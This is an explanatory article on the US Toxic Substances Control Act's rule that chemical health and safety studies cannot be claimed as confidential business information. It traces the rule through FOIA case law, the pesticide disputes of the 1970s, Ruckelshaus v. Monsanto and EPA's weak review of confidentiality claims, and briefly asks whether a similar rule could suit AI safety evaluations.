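# Why health and safety studies cannot be kept secret under the US Toxic Substances Control Act, and whether the same rule could work for AI safety evaluations

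## What the law says: business secrets, safety studies and the two limits

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA) is the main US law on industrial chemicals. To administer it, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) collects business secrets from chemical companies, such as recipes, customer lists and production volumes. TSCA forbids EPA to disclose these secrets, but section 14(b)(2) exempts studies of what a chemical does to people or the environment from that protection. A company therefore generally cannot keep secret a finding that its product causes tumours in rats. Two kinds of information stay protected even within a study: information that discloses how a company makes or processes the chemical, and the proportions of a mixture.

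Congress decided whether the results of chemical safety tests can be business secrets. The same question now arises for developers of artificial intelligence (AI), who test whether their models can cause serious harm.

### What TSCA covers

The U.S. Code defines a chemical substance as any organic or inorganic substance "of a particular molecular identity". The definition excludes pesticides, tobacco, nuclear material, ammunition, food, drugs, cosmetics and medical devices, most of which have their own regulators. It still covers common industrial chemicals, such as solvents, dyes, flame retardants and the ingredients of plastics. Several of the exclusions depend on use, so TSCA can cover a compound when it is used as a degreasing solvent but not when it is used as a drug ingredient. A mixture is, roughly, two or more substances combined without a chemical reaction, such as paint or cleaning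 fluid.

The Act defines a health and safety study broadly, as "any study of any effect of a chemical substance or mixture" on health, the environment or both. Its examples include epidemiological studies, studies of workers' exposure, toxicological, clinical and ecological studies, and any test that a company performs under the Act. The definition also covers "underlying information", such as the data behind a study's conclusions. A study counts regardless of who paid for it, how good it is or whether it found harm. But in *Environmental Defense Fund v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, Judge Edwards (2024) wrote for a federal appeals court that a study consists of the evaluation of a chemical's effects and the data that support it, and does not necessarily include everything else in the same document.

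### How studies reach EPA

The exclusion applies only to studies that companies submit under TSCA, so the duties to submit studies matter as much as the rule on secrecy. There are four main duties.

Section 4 of the Act gives EPA two main grounds for ordering a company to test a chemical. Either the chemical may present an unreasonable risk, or companies make it in substantial quantities and substantial amounts reach people or the environment. In both cases, EPA must also find that existing information is insufficient to judge the chemical's effects and that testing is necessary to fill the gap. EPA can require tests for cancer, mutations, birth defects, behavioural disorders and other effects, and it sets the protocol. It can also demand new information when it needs it to review a new chemical or evaluate the risk of an existing one.

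Toxicity tests are expensive, and one of the better commercial reasons for keeping the results secret is that a rival making the same chemical could rely on them without paying. Section 4 deals with this problem through reimbursement instead of secrecy. EPA must excuse the rival from repeating the test, but unless the companies agree on terms themselves, it must also order the rival to pay a fair share of the cost. This right to reimbursement lasts at least five years from the day the first company submits its results.

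Premanufacture notices give EPA studies of chemicals that are not yet on the market. Section 5 of the Act requires a company to notify EPA at least 90 days before it starts to make a new chemical, meaning one that is missing from EPA's published inventory of chemicals in US commerce. The notice must include any information the company possesses or controls on the chemical's effects on health or the environment, and describe any other such information that the company knows of or can reasonably find. The duty to notify does not by itself require new tests, but if EPA finds the information insufficient for a reasoned evaluation, it must issue an order prohibiting or limiting manufacture to the extent necessary to protect against an unreasonable risk. A company must also notify EPA if it plans to put an existing chemical to what EPA has classed as a "significant new use."

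Section 8, titled *Reporting and retention of information* in the U.S. Code, contains the other two duties. Section 8(d), which concerns existing studies, directs EPA to make rules requiring companies to submit lists of health and safety studies, including those they conducted, commissioned or merely know of, along with copies. The lists cover studies done "at any time", and EPA can demand a copy from anyone who has one, not just the manufacturer.

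Under section 8(e), a company must inform EPA immediately, without being asked, if it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that its chemical presents a substantial risk of injury. The duty does not apply if the company actually knows that EPA has already been adequately informed. These reports are called substantial risk notices. They are often based on studies, but other evidence, such as a cluster of sick workers, might be enough to require one.

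### Business secrets and the Freedom of Information Act

Confidential business information (CBI) is the usual name for trade secrets and other commercial information that a company asks EPA to keep from the public. TSCA's test for what to protect comes from the Freedom of Information Act of 1966 (FOIA). Under FOIA, anyone can ask a federal agency for its records, and the agency must provide them unless an exemption applies. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and any privileged or confidential "commercial or financial information" that a person or company has given to the agency.

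FOIA does not define "confidential", and for 45 years the leading definition came from a 1974 federal appeals court decision. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* explains that the court treated information as confidential if releasing it would make it harder for the government to obtain such information in future, or would substantially harm the competitive position of the company that supplied it. In 1992 the same court limited this test to information that companies had to submit, and made it easier for information they gave voluntarily to qualify as confidential.

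The Supreme Court rejected the test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much every store in the country took in food stamps each year. The department released the names and addresses of more than 321,000 retailers but withheld the amounts. After a trial, a district court found the predicted competitive harm speculative and ordered the department to release the amounts. The department decided not to appeal, so a trade group for grocers took over the case, lost in the court of appeals and won in the Supreme Court.

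Justice Gorsuch, writing for a majority of six, looked at what "confidential" ordinarily meant in 1966 and found no mention of competitive harm in the dictionaries. According to the Department of Justice's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a summary of the opinions, the Court held that commercial information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. The Court left open whether the assurance is necessary. Justice Breyer, joined by two colleagues, agreed that the old test was too strict but would still have required "genuine harm" to the owner's business. Without that requirement, he argued, a company and an agency could keep information secret whenever both preferred to. He added that embarrassment alone should not count as harm.

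His worry applies well to safety data. A toxicity study that a manufacturer has never shown to anyone is plainly private, and releasing it may embarrass the manufacturer without telling competitors anything useful. The old test would have required the company to point to some competitive injury, but the company can meet the new one largely by showing that it keeps the study private.

Exemption 4 protects most, but not all, of the commercial information that companies keep private, because it also matters whether they could expect the government to keep it confidential. The Department of Justice's *Step-by-Step Guide* has agencies ask up to three questions. They first ask whether the submitter customarily keeps the information private. If so, they ask whether the government expressly or impliedly promised confidentiality. If it made no promise, they ask whether it indicated at the time that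 it would publish the information. A yes to the last question normally defeats the claim, since a company that has been warned of publication can't reasonably expect secrecy. If the government gave no indication either way, the guide favours the company. A legislature that wants certain information made public can therefore give companies clear warning before they submit it or, as Congress did in TSCA, make the exemption inapplicable.

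### Section 14, step by step

Under section 14(a) of TSCA (15 U.S.C. § 2613(a)), EPA "shall not disclose" information it obtained under the Act if FOIA's exemption 4 covers the information and the company has properly claimed confidentiality. This is stricter than FOIA alone, which allows an agency to withhold exempt records but does not forbid it to release them. An official who knowingly and wilfully discloses protected information faces up to a year in prison.

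Since the 2016 rewrite of TSCA, a company claiming confidentiality must state, among other things, that it has a reasonable basis to conclude that disclosure is likely to cause substantial harm to its competitive position. The Supreme Court removed this harm test from exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act in 2019, but it is still part of a TSCA claim.

The last sentence of subsection (a) also bars EPA from using FOIA's exemption 3 to defend itself when a requester sues over a refusal based on the ban. Exemption 3 lets agencies withhold records that another statute protects from disclosure, and EPA might otherwise have tried to treat section 14 as such a statute. The Department of Agriculture had relied on exemption 3, unsuccessfully, in the food stamp case.

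Under the exclusion in subsection (b)(2), the ban "does not prohibit the disclosure" of a health and safety study on two groups of chemicals. The first is chemicals and mixtures that someone has offered for commercial distribution by the date of disclosure, so a study that a company did in secret ten years before launch loses its protection once the product is on sale. The second is chemicals for which section 4 requires testing or section 5 requires a notice, so the exclusion can apply before a new chemical reaches any customer, while EPA is still deciding whether to allow it. A substance that has never left the laboratory, and for which the Act requires neither a test nor a notice, falls in neither group.

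The exclusion covers both a study and the information that EPA draws from it. A company cannot keep a table of tumour counts secret by sending EPA the table without the report.

### The two limits

The last sentence of subsection (b)(2) sets both limits. That provision does not authorise the release of information that "discloses processes used in the manufacturing or processing" of a chemical or mixture. It also does not authorise disclosing what portion of a mixture any one substance makes up.

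Suppose a company makes a plastic softener with an unusual tin catalyst, and its rat study lists the traces of tin left in the test sample. A competitor would learn from that line which catalyst to buy, so the process limit applies and the exclusion does not authorize EPA to release it. The doses, organ weights and tumour counts reveal nothing about the catalyst, so they remain open.

As Congress wrote it, the mixture limit protects only the proportions of a mixture. If a study tests whether a cleaning fluid made of 70 parts of one solvent, 25 of a second and 5 of a third irritates the skin, EPA can release the irritation scores but not those proportions. The limit does not cover a list of the ingredients, though a company might argue that a particular ingredient reveals a process.

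Information that falls within a limit can be kept secret only if the company makes a valid claim under the ordinary rule of subsection (a). Edwards therefore calls this information "eligible" for CBI protection. In practice the claim is easy to make, because the Act generally excuses companies from giving EPA detailed reasons for (or "substantiating") claims that cover manufacturing processes or the full composition of mixtures.

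The process limit covers information "including formulas (including molecular structures)" that discloses a process, and the words in the inner parentheses are hard to interpret. On the most natural reading, a molecular structure is protected only when it discloses a process. If chemists know several ways to make a simple molecule, its structure doesn't reveal which one a company uses, whereas a polymer's full chemical name may list the materials used to make it. Companies have an obvious interest in a wider reading that protects all molecular structures. The difference matters because a study without the chemical's name is of little use to a worker who wants to know whether it covers the substance she handles. When the specific identity stays confidential, the public gets a generic name that describes the structure only in part.

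### Mixed documents and requests from the public

A laboratory report may mention a customer or a marketing plan on the same page as the results. Under subsection (b)(1), protected information stays protected when it is mixed with unprotected information. EPA therefore has to go through a document and black out the protected parts, such as a customer's name in a toxicity report. A company cannot withhold a whole report just because one paragraph of it is confidential.

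Under subsection (b)(5), if someone files a FOIA request for information that subsection (b) leaves unprotected, EPA "may not deny the request" on the basis of exemption 4. The meaning of "confidential" in that exemption, including the reading in *Argus Leader*, therefore doesn't matter for health and safety studies. EPA can still use FOIA's other exemptions where they apply.

### A permission to disclose, not an order to publish

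Section 14 of TSCA does not require EPA to publish safety studies. The exclusion lifts a ban on disclosure, and subsection (b)(5) removes a ground for refusing a request. Suppose EPA receives a study showing that a widely sold solvent damages the liver. EPA can post the study on its website the next morning without violating section 14, and if a resident near the factory files a FOIA request, EPA cannot use exemption 4 to refuse it. But if nobody asks, EPA can also leave the study in its files without violating section 14.

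The court, in the opinion Edwards wrote, read the Act the same way. It said that TSCA "permits, but does not require" EPA to disclose information outside the ban, and that where Congress wanted publication, it said so expressly. One example the court gave is a provision that requires EPA to make five categories of information available, including risk evaluation studies.

The four routes differ in whether EPA must make the information public. For tests under section 4, EPA must announce the receipt of results within 15 days and make them available "for examination by any person", except as section 14 otherwise provides. Premanufacture notices must be open to "interested persons", again subject to section 14. In both cases, the exclusion does more than permit disclosure, because it narrows an exception to EPA's duty to disclose. Sections 8(d) and 8(e) contain no such duty. A company's neighbours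 and workers would probably most like to read its warnings of substantial risk, which it submits under section 8(e). Unless another provision applies, the public sees those warnings only if EPA chooses to release them or someone knows enough to ask for them.

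## 1972 to 1984: how Congress came to treat safety data differently from trade secrets

The exclusion for health and safety studies came out of a dispute over pesticides, which are covered not by TSCA but by the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act of 1947 (FIFRA). A company must register a pesticide with the government before selling it, and it supports its application with tests of whether the product works and what it does to people, animals and plants. The original FIFRA prohibited officials from disclosing a product's formula but did not mention test data. The Department of Agriculture, which ran the system until EPA took over in 1970, kept the data confidential anyway.

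### The pesticide amendments of 1972

In 1972 Congress turned FIFRA from a labelling law into a full system of regulation. It ordered EPA to publish the data behind each registration within 30 days of granting it, but prohibited EPA from publishing anything that it judged to contain or relate to trade secrets or confidential commercial information. Congress also let EPA rely on one company's tests when considering a rival's application, provided the rival offered reasonable compensation and the tests were not trade secrets.

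Congress did not define "trade secret". If the term covered only recipes and manufacturing methods, EPA had to publish the toxicity studies, and rivals could rely on them for a fee. If it covered whole studies, EPA would have little left to publish, and the first company to test a chemical could stop EPA from using the results for anyone else's registration. Companies pointed to the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American case law. It defines a trade secret to include any "compilation of information" that a business uses and that gives it an advantage over competitors who lack it. An expensive study that a competitor needs for its own registration fits that definition quite well.

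EPA took the narrow view. *TSCA Protects Confidential Chemical Identities In Health and Safety Studies From Disclosure* (Duvall and Franz, 2012) traces how the agency's position developed. Duvall is a lawyer in private practice and Franz worked for the chemical industry's trade association, so they are partisan, but they quote the documents at length. In 1975 EPA proposed rules on the basis that data about a pesticide's effects on humans "cannot qualify for confidential treatment". Its general counsel then gave the full legal argument in Opinion 76-8, dated March 5, 1976, and concluded that test data as such were not entitled to confidentiality. EPA would withhold only confidential formulas, information on manufacturing and quality control, and information in applications it had not yet approved, including when these appeared in a study.

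The general counsel had two reasons. First, the duty to publish and the system of paid sharing would achieve little if companies could classify the tests as trade secrets. Second, he thought disclosure was unlikely to cause substantial competitive harm, because a rival that used the data would have to pay for them. Neither reason applied to formulas. He argued that publishing a formula would not help anyone scrutinise the tests and would often reveal how the company made the product.

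EPA began to notify companies that it would release their studies, and several sued. One was Chevron, which received four letters between June and August 1976 about tests it had submitted over some twenty years. In *Chevron Chemical Co. v. Costle* (1978), Judge William Schwarzer of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected both of the general counsel's reasons. The Senate's version of the 1972 bill would have let EPA release even trade secrets to protect public health, but the committee that reconciled the two chambers' bills removed that exception and kept the protection for trade secrets. As for competitive harm, a rival had to pay only a share of the cost of the tests, which could be much less than the advantage Chevron would lose. A rival could also use the published data abroad without paying anything.

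Schwarzer sent the matter back to EPA without finding that Chevron's studies were trade secrets. EPA had to consider factors such as what the data cost to develop and how much they would help competitors. EPA had objected that it could not review so much material item by item. Schwarzer answered, "Administrative impracticality does not, however, justify disregard of the law." His decision is a persuasive reading of the 1972 amendments, because Congress had considered a broader right of disclosure and dropped it. But by the time he ruled, Congress had already adopted EPA's view in TSCA.

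### How the answer reached TSCA

Members of Congress had introduced bills on toxic chemicals since 1971. All the bills protected trade secrets, but none made an exception for safety studies until 1976. At hearings in 1975, environmental groups warned that this would repeat the problem with pesticides. One witness told senators that toxicology "appears to be a trade secret" under the bill, since nothing in it provided for release. Jacqueline Warren of the Environmental Defense Fund asked the House to specify that health and safety data were not proprietary. In a report commissioned by EPA, the National Academy of Sciences recommended that the public be able to inspect any information an agency holds on the hazards of a chemical it regulates.

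The exclusion first appeared in a House bill of May 26, 1976, less than three months after Opinion 76-8. As Duvall and Franz report, the House committee wrote that the exclusion's purpose was to "clarify that health and safety information is not entitled to confidential treatment". The committee added that nobody should infer from the clause that such information would otherwise have been confidential. It presumably added this to avoid weakening EPA's position on pesticides, where the first lawsuit had begun in June, a month before the committee reported the bill. The clause became law that October with minor edits.

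In *Seeking a Truce in the Environmental Information Wars*, law professor O'Reilly (2000) describes the clause as part of a trade. Advocacy groups persuaded Congress to treat safety studies like the emissions and effluent data that air and water pollution laws had already made public. In return, industry got a ban on disclosing its other commercial secrets. O'Reilly places the closest debate in the final days before Congress passed the Act, but the main idea had been in the House bill since May.

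### The clause of 1976 and the clause today

The main terms of the exclusion have barely changed. The pre-2016 wording, in the U.S. Code's *15 USC 2613*, contains the same key phrase ("does not prohibit the disclosure of"), applies to the same chemicals and also stops EPA from using exemption 4 to refuse a request.

The 1976 process limit applied to "any data which discloses processes used in the manufacturing or processing" of a chemical or mixture. The present version says "information" instead of "data" and adds "including formulas (including molecular structures)". Under the 1976 wording, a company that wanted to hide a structure had to argue that the structure disclosed a process or was not part of the study. The mixture limit was essentially the same as now.

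The House committee wrote in its report that the mixture limit was meant to protect the "specific formulation of a mixture", but not to stop EPA from listing the ingredients by order of quantity. EPA could therefore name the three solvents in the earlier cleaning fluid example, largest first, without giving their proportions. Duvall and Franz argue that "specific formulation" includes the ingredients' names where these are secret, and note that several of the witnesses who wanted open studies in 1975 accepted that "secret formulas" should stay confidential. Their reading is hard to reconcile with the committee's remark about listing ingredients. But Congress did not mention chemical names in the clause, and this omission led to decades of argument between EPA and the industry.

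The rules around the clause were simpler in 1976. A company could mark whatever it believed was confidential, and the Act did not require it to state a reason. EPA generally had to give the company 30 days' notice before releasing marked material, but not before releasing a health and safety study, except for the parts within the two limits.

### The study as property

In the debate over the 1972 amendments, Representative Kyl told the House that developing and testing a single pesticide cost $12 million to $14 million. If a competitor could use the results without permission, he argued, nobody would do the research. W. R. Poage, who chaired the Agriculture Committee, said the House bill was meant to keep one company's research from "being pirated by another company".

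The argument is that companies will develop fewer new chemicals and test them less if they expect rivals to use their test data. A pesticide might be easy to copy once invented, but a copy is worthless without a registration, which requires years of tests. The tests are therefore a barrier to entry. If the regulator publishes them and lets a rival submit them, the rival can reach the market without the expense of testing and undercut the company that paid.

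Patents solve only part of this problem. Some chemicals can't be patented, so the cost of the tests may be the inventor's only protection. For the others, a company usually applies for a patent years before it has permission to sell, so much of the patent's term, then 17 years, could pass before the first sale. Published studies may also give competitors hints about a company's research. Even if American law keeps rivals from using a study in the United States, it can't stop them from submitting a published copy to a regulator in another country.

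Opponents in the House replied that secrecy could keep out competitors long after a patent had expired. Representative Kastenmeier argued that the owner of the only safety data could indefinitely refuse to let others use it. The Senate Agriculture Committee defended the duplicate testing this would cause, arguing that a second set of tests would serve as a check on the first. That is a reasonable scientific argument, but repeating the tests costs more than letting outside scientists review the first set.

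### The people exposed

The case for disclosure starts with the people who eat, drink or breathe the chemical. They are harmed if the manufacturer or the regulator makes a mistake, and they usually cannot test the product themselves. *Disclosure of Pesticide Safety Data* (Safir and Davis, 1982) reported that manufacturers made more than 1.4 billion pounds of pesticides a year, in about 40,000 products. The public had to trust EPA's judgment of these products, and EPA had to trust the companies and laboratories that supplied the data.

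That trust weakened in the mid-1970s, when federal investigators discovered fraudulent research at Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, the country's largest private pesticide-testing laboratory. EPA found many of the laboratory's tests invalid. In 1982 the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, said that some 200 pesticides registered on the basis of the laboratory's studies were still in use and that the public still had no access to the studies.

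In February 1976, three EPA lawyers resigned to protest what they saw as the agency's failure to regulate toxic chemicals. They testified that EPA had identified about 100 pesticides suspected of causing cancer, using data that companies had submitted to show the products were safe, and that they had been unable to see the list even while they worked there (House Committee on Government Operations, *EPA's Implementation of the Pesticides Control Act*, 1976). One of them, Frank Sizemore, also described some of the industry's data as "inaccurate, sloppy, and even fraudulent".

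If the lawyers were right, the warning signs were already in EPA's files, and publishing them would have let others press EPA to act. The laboratory scandal is weaker evidence for disclosure, because federal investigators uncovered the fraud, and a reader of the finished reports might not have noticed anything wrong. Still, once EPA knew that tests were unreliable, disclosure would have let outsiders see which products depended on them.

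McGarity and Shapiro (1980) weighed the arguments for and against disclosure in *The Trade Secret Status of Health and Safety Testing Information*, published in the *Harvard Law Review*. The Cato Institute summarized their main arguments that year in a magazine piece, *Trade Secrets and Disclosure*. With disclosure, scientists outside the agency could catch what its own staff missed, and consumers could decide for themselves whether to accept a risk that the agency had judged acceptable for the average person. Disclosure would also spare companies from repeating tests, some of which endangered human subjects, and help researchers whose work depended on the findings.

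McGarity and Shapiro accepted that disclosure could weaken the incentive to do research. But they concluded that the economic evidence favoured disclosure, even if the only alternative to complete secrecy was complete disclosure. Patents and imperfect competition already gave innovators considerable protection, and the industry had not shown that its profits were low enough to need secrecy as well. McGarity and Shapiro thought the companies should have to prove their case because they had the relevant financial information.

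Their argument about the burden of proof is sensible, but it doesn't settle how much secrecy encourages research. The two theories also conflict less than they seem to. The people exposed need to read a study, while an inventor mainly needs to stop a rival from using it to win approval. A regulator can meet both needs by letting everyone read the study but refusing to count it in a rival's favour.

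### The compromise of 1978

Congress used this distinction in the Federal Pesticide Act of 1978, which amended FIFRA again. The U.S. Supreme Court later described how the system worked. For ten years after a pesticide with a new active ingredient was registered, EPA could not use the original company's data to support a rival's application without that company's consent. For other data, and for this data after the ten years ended, a rival could rely on a study if it offered to pay. Fifteen years after the original company submitted a study, rivals could use it for free.

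Suppose a company submitted studies of a new weedkiller in 1979 and registered it in 1980. Until 1990, a rival would have needed the company's permission to rely on those studies. From then until 1994, it could have relied on them without permission if it offered to pay, and after that it could have used them for free. If the two companies couldn't agree on a price, either could have demanded binding arbitration.

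Disclosure to the public followed separate rules. Congress made all information on the "objectives, methodology, results, or significance of any test" of a registered pesticide available, even if it was a trade secret. It exempted manufacturing processes, as TSCA did, along with the identity and quantity of deliberately added inert ingredients and methods of detecting them. EPA could override these exemptions if disclosure was necessary to protect against an unreasonable risk.

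To deal with foreign markets, Congress prohibited EPA from giving the data to representatives of foreign or multinational pesticide companies without the owner's consent. Because of this rule, anyone who requests a pesticide study from EPA must still sign an "Affirmation of Non-multinational Status". TSCA's exclusion has no such condition, though TSCA does make rivals share the cost of tests that EPA has ordered.

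McGarity and Shapiro preferred compensated disclosure to either extreme but doubted it would be easy to run. Someone had to decide which documents counted as health and safety studies, what they were worth, and how to divide the cost among later users. They proposed that Congress make all test data public and give the original company a fixed lead time, during which the agency would not rely on the data for a competitor. That would avoid arguments over price, but an American lead time would not bind foreign regulators.

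Safir and Davis found that four years after the compromise, EPA had "scarcely" implemented the disclosure rules, partly because companies had obtained injunctions or agreements that stopped it and partly because EPA's new leadership was not keen on disclosure. Pesticide manufacturers proposed a public "reading room" where visitors would see companies' summaries instead of the raw data. Unions and environmental groups objected that they needed the full data to check the companies' claims. EPA's deputy administrator, John Hernandez, warned Congress that the plan could destroy public confidence in the agency's decisions, and the proposal's backers eventually dropped it.

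In court, the companies argued that disclosure took their property without compensation. One company, Mobay, complained that Congress had turned its private library of research into a public one and left the company with only a library card. In 1982 a federal appeals court ruled against Mobay, reasoning that a company that submits data to obtain a registration keeps no property right in the data beyond what federal law provides.

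### *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984)

Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on the health, safety and environmental data it submitted for its pesticides. It sued EPA and won in a federal district court in Missouri. The judge declared the data-sharing and disclosure provisions unconstitutional. The judge also saw little public benefit in disclosure, reasoning that people could already learn from EPA's approval and the product's label that the pesticide was safe.

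The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution allows the government to take private property for public use only if it pays just compensation. Justice Blackmun, writing for the Supreme Court, first considered whether trade secrets were property. State law defines property, and Missouri treated trade secrets as property. An owner can sell a trade secret or put it in a trust, and it passes to the trustee if the owner goes bankrupt, as other property does. The Court therefore held that the Fifth Amendment protected Monsanto's data to the extent that they were trade secrets under Missouri law. This gave Monsanto more than the appeals court had given Mobay.

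The Court then considered whether disclosure would *take* this property. It focused on whether disclosure would upset a "reasonable investment-backed expectation", roughly one that an investor had good grounds to rely on. The answer depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted the data, rather than when it did the research.

| Date of submission | The law on secrecy at the time | Could disclosure be a taking? |
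| --- | --- | --- |
| Before October 22, 1972 | FIFRA did not address the secrecy of test data | No |
| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | FIFRA barred EPA from disclosing trade secrets, and companies could mark them | Yes |
| From October 1, 1978 | FIFRA allowed EPA to disclose most safety data | No |

The government had given Monsanto an explicit guarantee only in the middle period. For data submitted before 1972, Monsanto relied on the Trade Secrets Act, a general law that makes it a crime for officials to disclose business secrets without authorisation. Blackmun answered that the Act was not a promise of confidentiality, and that a company in such a heavily regulated industry should have known that Congress might later choose disclosure. Justice O'Connor dissented on this point because she did not see why a ban backed by criminal penalties should create a weaker expectation of confidentiality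 than the ban in the 1972 amendments. Her objection is strong, but it doesn't affect data submitted after 1978.

From October 1978, Monsanto knew that EPA could publish any study it submitted. It could not reasonably expect more secrecy than the statute offered, so EPA would break no promise by publishing. Monsanto replied that the government was making it surrender property in order to obtain a registration. The Court pointed out that Monsanto did not dispute the government's power to regulate pesticides, and that it could keep its data secret by selling only abroad. The Court reasoned that if a company knows the conditions, and they are rationally related to a legitimate government interest, a voluntary submission in exchange for the benefits of registration "can hardly be called a taking". "Voluntary" is a little generous when the alternative is to give up the American market, but Monsanto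 did have a choice, and it had continued to expand its research and submit data after 1978.

For the data from the middle period, the Court held that any taking was for a public use. It disagreed with the district judge about the value of disclosure, saying that publication provides a check on EPA's decisions and lets people judge risks peculiar to their own use of a product. Even where the government had promised secrecy, Monsanto had no right to an injunction. It could only sue for compensation afterwards under the Tucker Act, which lets people bring such claims against the federal government. The Court therefore set aside the lower court's judgment.

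In a footnote, Blackmun distinguished two ways a company can lose money when EPA publishes its study. If a rival uses the data to register a competing product or improve its own technology, the company loses its competitive edge, and that may be a taking. If customers learn of "harmful side effects" and stop buying because the product is worth less to them than they had thought, the lost profit "cannot constitute the taking of a trade secret". So even a company with a valid property right in its study has no constitutional claim to profits that depend on buyers not knowing what the study found.

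The decision was about FIFRA, but most of its reasoning also applies to TSCA. TSCA has contained the exclusion from the start, so companies have always submitted studies under the Act knowing that EPA might disclose them. The idea of an exchange fits some submissions better than others. A company that submits studies with a premanufacture notice is trying to bring a new chemical to market, much like an applicant for a pesticide registration. A company that must hand over old studies of a chemical it already sells gets no new permission in return. The same difficulty could arise if Congress demanded safety tests from AI developers without offering them a licence.

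## 1977 to 2015: claims accepted unread, then EPA's attempt to enforce the rule

From 1977, when TSCA took effect, chemical companies had no right to keep most of their safety studies secret, but in practice they usually could. Companies marked studies as confidential, EPA accepted most of the claims without reviewing them, and people who looked for a study often found a copy with the chemical's name blacked out. In 2010 EPA announced that it would check these claims and reject most of those that hid a chemical's name. The chemical industry objected that the rule against keeping studies secret had never applied to confidential names.

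### Why companies claimed so much

A company often only had to tick a box on a form to claim confidentiality. It paid no fee and faced no penalty for a false claim. EPA then kept the information secret unless it successfully challenged the claim, even if the Act plainly excluded the information from protection.

*Worse than we thought* (Denison, 2010) describes how EPA challenged a claim, drawing on a report that the agency had commissioned in 1992. Richard Denison was a scientist at the Environmental Defense Fund, which had long campaigned for disclosure. EPA staff first asked the company to substantiate its claim. If the answer did not persuade them, they asked the company to consent to the release of the information. If the company refused, they had to convince EPA's lawyers that the case justified a formal denial. EPA then sent the denial by certified mail and waited 30 days, in case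 the company sued to stop the release.

EPA's staff also had personal reasons to be cautious. An official who wrongly disclosed confidential information could go to prison, but nobody was punished for withholding an animal study.

Keeping the data confidential also burdened EPA and limited other agencies' use of it. GAO, the audit office of Congress, reported in *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1994) that EPA staff could discuss confidential chemicals only in secure areas. They had to lock up their meeting notes and erase their computers' memory after processing confidential data. GAO compared this to the protection of information classed as "secret" for national security. Other federal agencies limited their requests for the data because they would have had to guard it in the same way, and state health officials could not see it at all.

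EPA usually asked for a company's reasons only after someone filed a FOIA request. But EPA did not publish a list of what companies had claimed, so outsiders often could not know that it held a study they might want. Denison points out that as companies made more claims, EPA could review a smaller share of them, which made it safer for companies to make more.

### The Hampshire study of 1992

EPA began a programme to review and challenge claims in August 1990. It found so many doubtful ones that it hired a consulting firm, Hampshire Research Associates, to study the problem. The firm's researchers had access to EPA's internal databases and to its records of what companies had submitted between 1979 and 1990. They counted the claims and examined whether they were valid. Denison gives their main figures:

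| Type of filing | Share with a confidentiality claim |
| --- | --- |
| Health and safety studies | More than 20% |
| Substantial risk notices | More than 25% |
| Records of significant adverse reactions, when EPA asked for them | About half |
| Premanufacture notices | More than 90% |

Companies claimed the chemical's name as confidential in 80% of the substantial risk notices that included a confidentiality claim. They therefore hid the name from the public in at least a fifth of all the substantial risk notices they sent to EPA.

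Claims also became more common. Until 1982 EPA required companies to give reasons when they made a claim about a new chemical. About 70% of the premanufacture notices from 1979 to 1982 claimed the chemical's name as confidential, and by 1990 the figure was 92%. Denison attributes part of the increase to EPA dropping the requirement. That is plausible, but the share of substantial risk notices with a claim also rose, from 15–18% in 1983–85 to 48% in 1990, even though the change did not apply to them. Companies had probably noticed that EPA rarely questioned a claim.

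The best evidence on whether the confidentiality claims were valid comes from EPA's reviews. GAO reports that EPA reviewed 351 health and safety studies between September 1990 and May 1991 and challenged the claims in 77 of them, and that in all 77 cases the company amended its claim. Some companies may have narrowed a claim instead of dropping it, and others may have given in to avoid an argument. Still, a company with a valuable secret would have had good reason to defend it.

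Some of the companies' explanations had little to do with competitors. One company had sent EPA a substantial risk notice and claimed its own name and the chemical's as confidential. When EPA asked why, it replied that the health effect was "highly unusual" and that it wanted to do more research before causing "premature and possibly unnecessary concern". Another company submitted a draft study of workers exposed to its chemicals and claimed the names of the company, the union, the plants and the chemicals as confidential. It had already given the study to the union, and it dropped every claim after discussions with EPA.

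The Hampshire researchers compared TSCA with the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986, which requires factories to report how much of certain toxic chemicals they release. In 1988 companies filed more than 70,000 forms under that law and made only 23 trade secret claims. A company could claim only the chemical's name as a secret. It had to give its reasons immediately, a senior official had to sign the claim, and a false claim carried penalties. Companies have less reason to hide a name on the 1986 law's published list of chemicals than the name of something they have just invented. But the researchers found that companies were far more likely to claim data as confidential under TSCA than nearly identical data under the 1986 law. The ease of making a TSCA claim seems to explain much of the difference.

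Twelve commentators from the chemical industry responded to the study, all sceptically. They argued that companies gave EPA information so that it could regulate chemicals, not so that it could distribute the data to others. This is hard to reconcile with the exclusion, which Congress wrote so that others could see safety studies. One commentator made the better point that naming a chemical before it reaches the market can reveal to competitors where a company's research is heading and how far it has got. EPA replied that it was concentrating on chemicals that had already passed its review. Most commentators accepted that companies made improper claims.

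### The 1994 plan and fourteen challenges a year

After several public meetings, EPA published an action plan in mid-1994. Much of it relied on persuasion. EPA would issue papers on the kinds of claims it would not accept, companies would voluntarily review their old claims, and the industry's trade association would run courses on how to make proper claims. EPA also considered changing its regulations to require companies to give reasons with each claim, have a senior official sign it, and justify it again later. In November, *Public Information and Confidentiality Regulations* (1994) proposed amendments to EPA's confidentiality rules.

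GAO thought EPA might face lawsuits and delays if it acted alone. GAO suggested that Congress amend TSCA to require companies to justify confidentiality claims when they made them, set time limits on those claims, punish false ones, and clarify that companies could not claim health and safety data as confidential. Congress did not rewrite the Act until 2016.

GAO, by then called the Government Accountability Office, reviewed the subject again in 2005 and found that EPA had not carried out most of the plan. EPA had made some changes, such as requiring companies to give reasons when they claimed a plant's location as confidential. But about 95% of premanufacture notices still contained a confidentiality claim, and EPA had not studied the validity of claims since 1992.

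The official in charge of challenges told GAO that EPA made about 14 a year. EPA lacked the staff to do more, so it concentrated on safety studies of chemicals already on the market and on claims that looked wrong. Companies withdrew nearly all the claims it challenged. Because EPA chose the most doubtful claims, the withdrawals are a poor guide to how many claims were invalid overall, but they do suggest that EPA could have opened many more studies by challenging more claims. In 1990–91 it had challenged claims in 77 studies in nine months, which would have taken more than five years at 14 a year.

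### Warnings about unnamed chemicals

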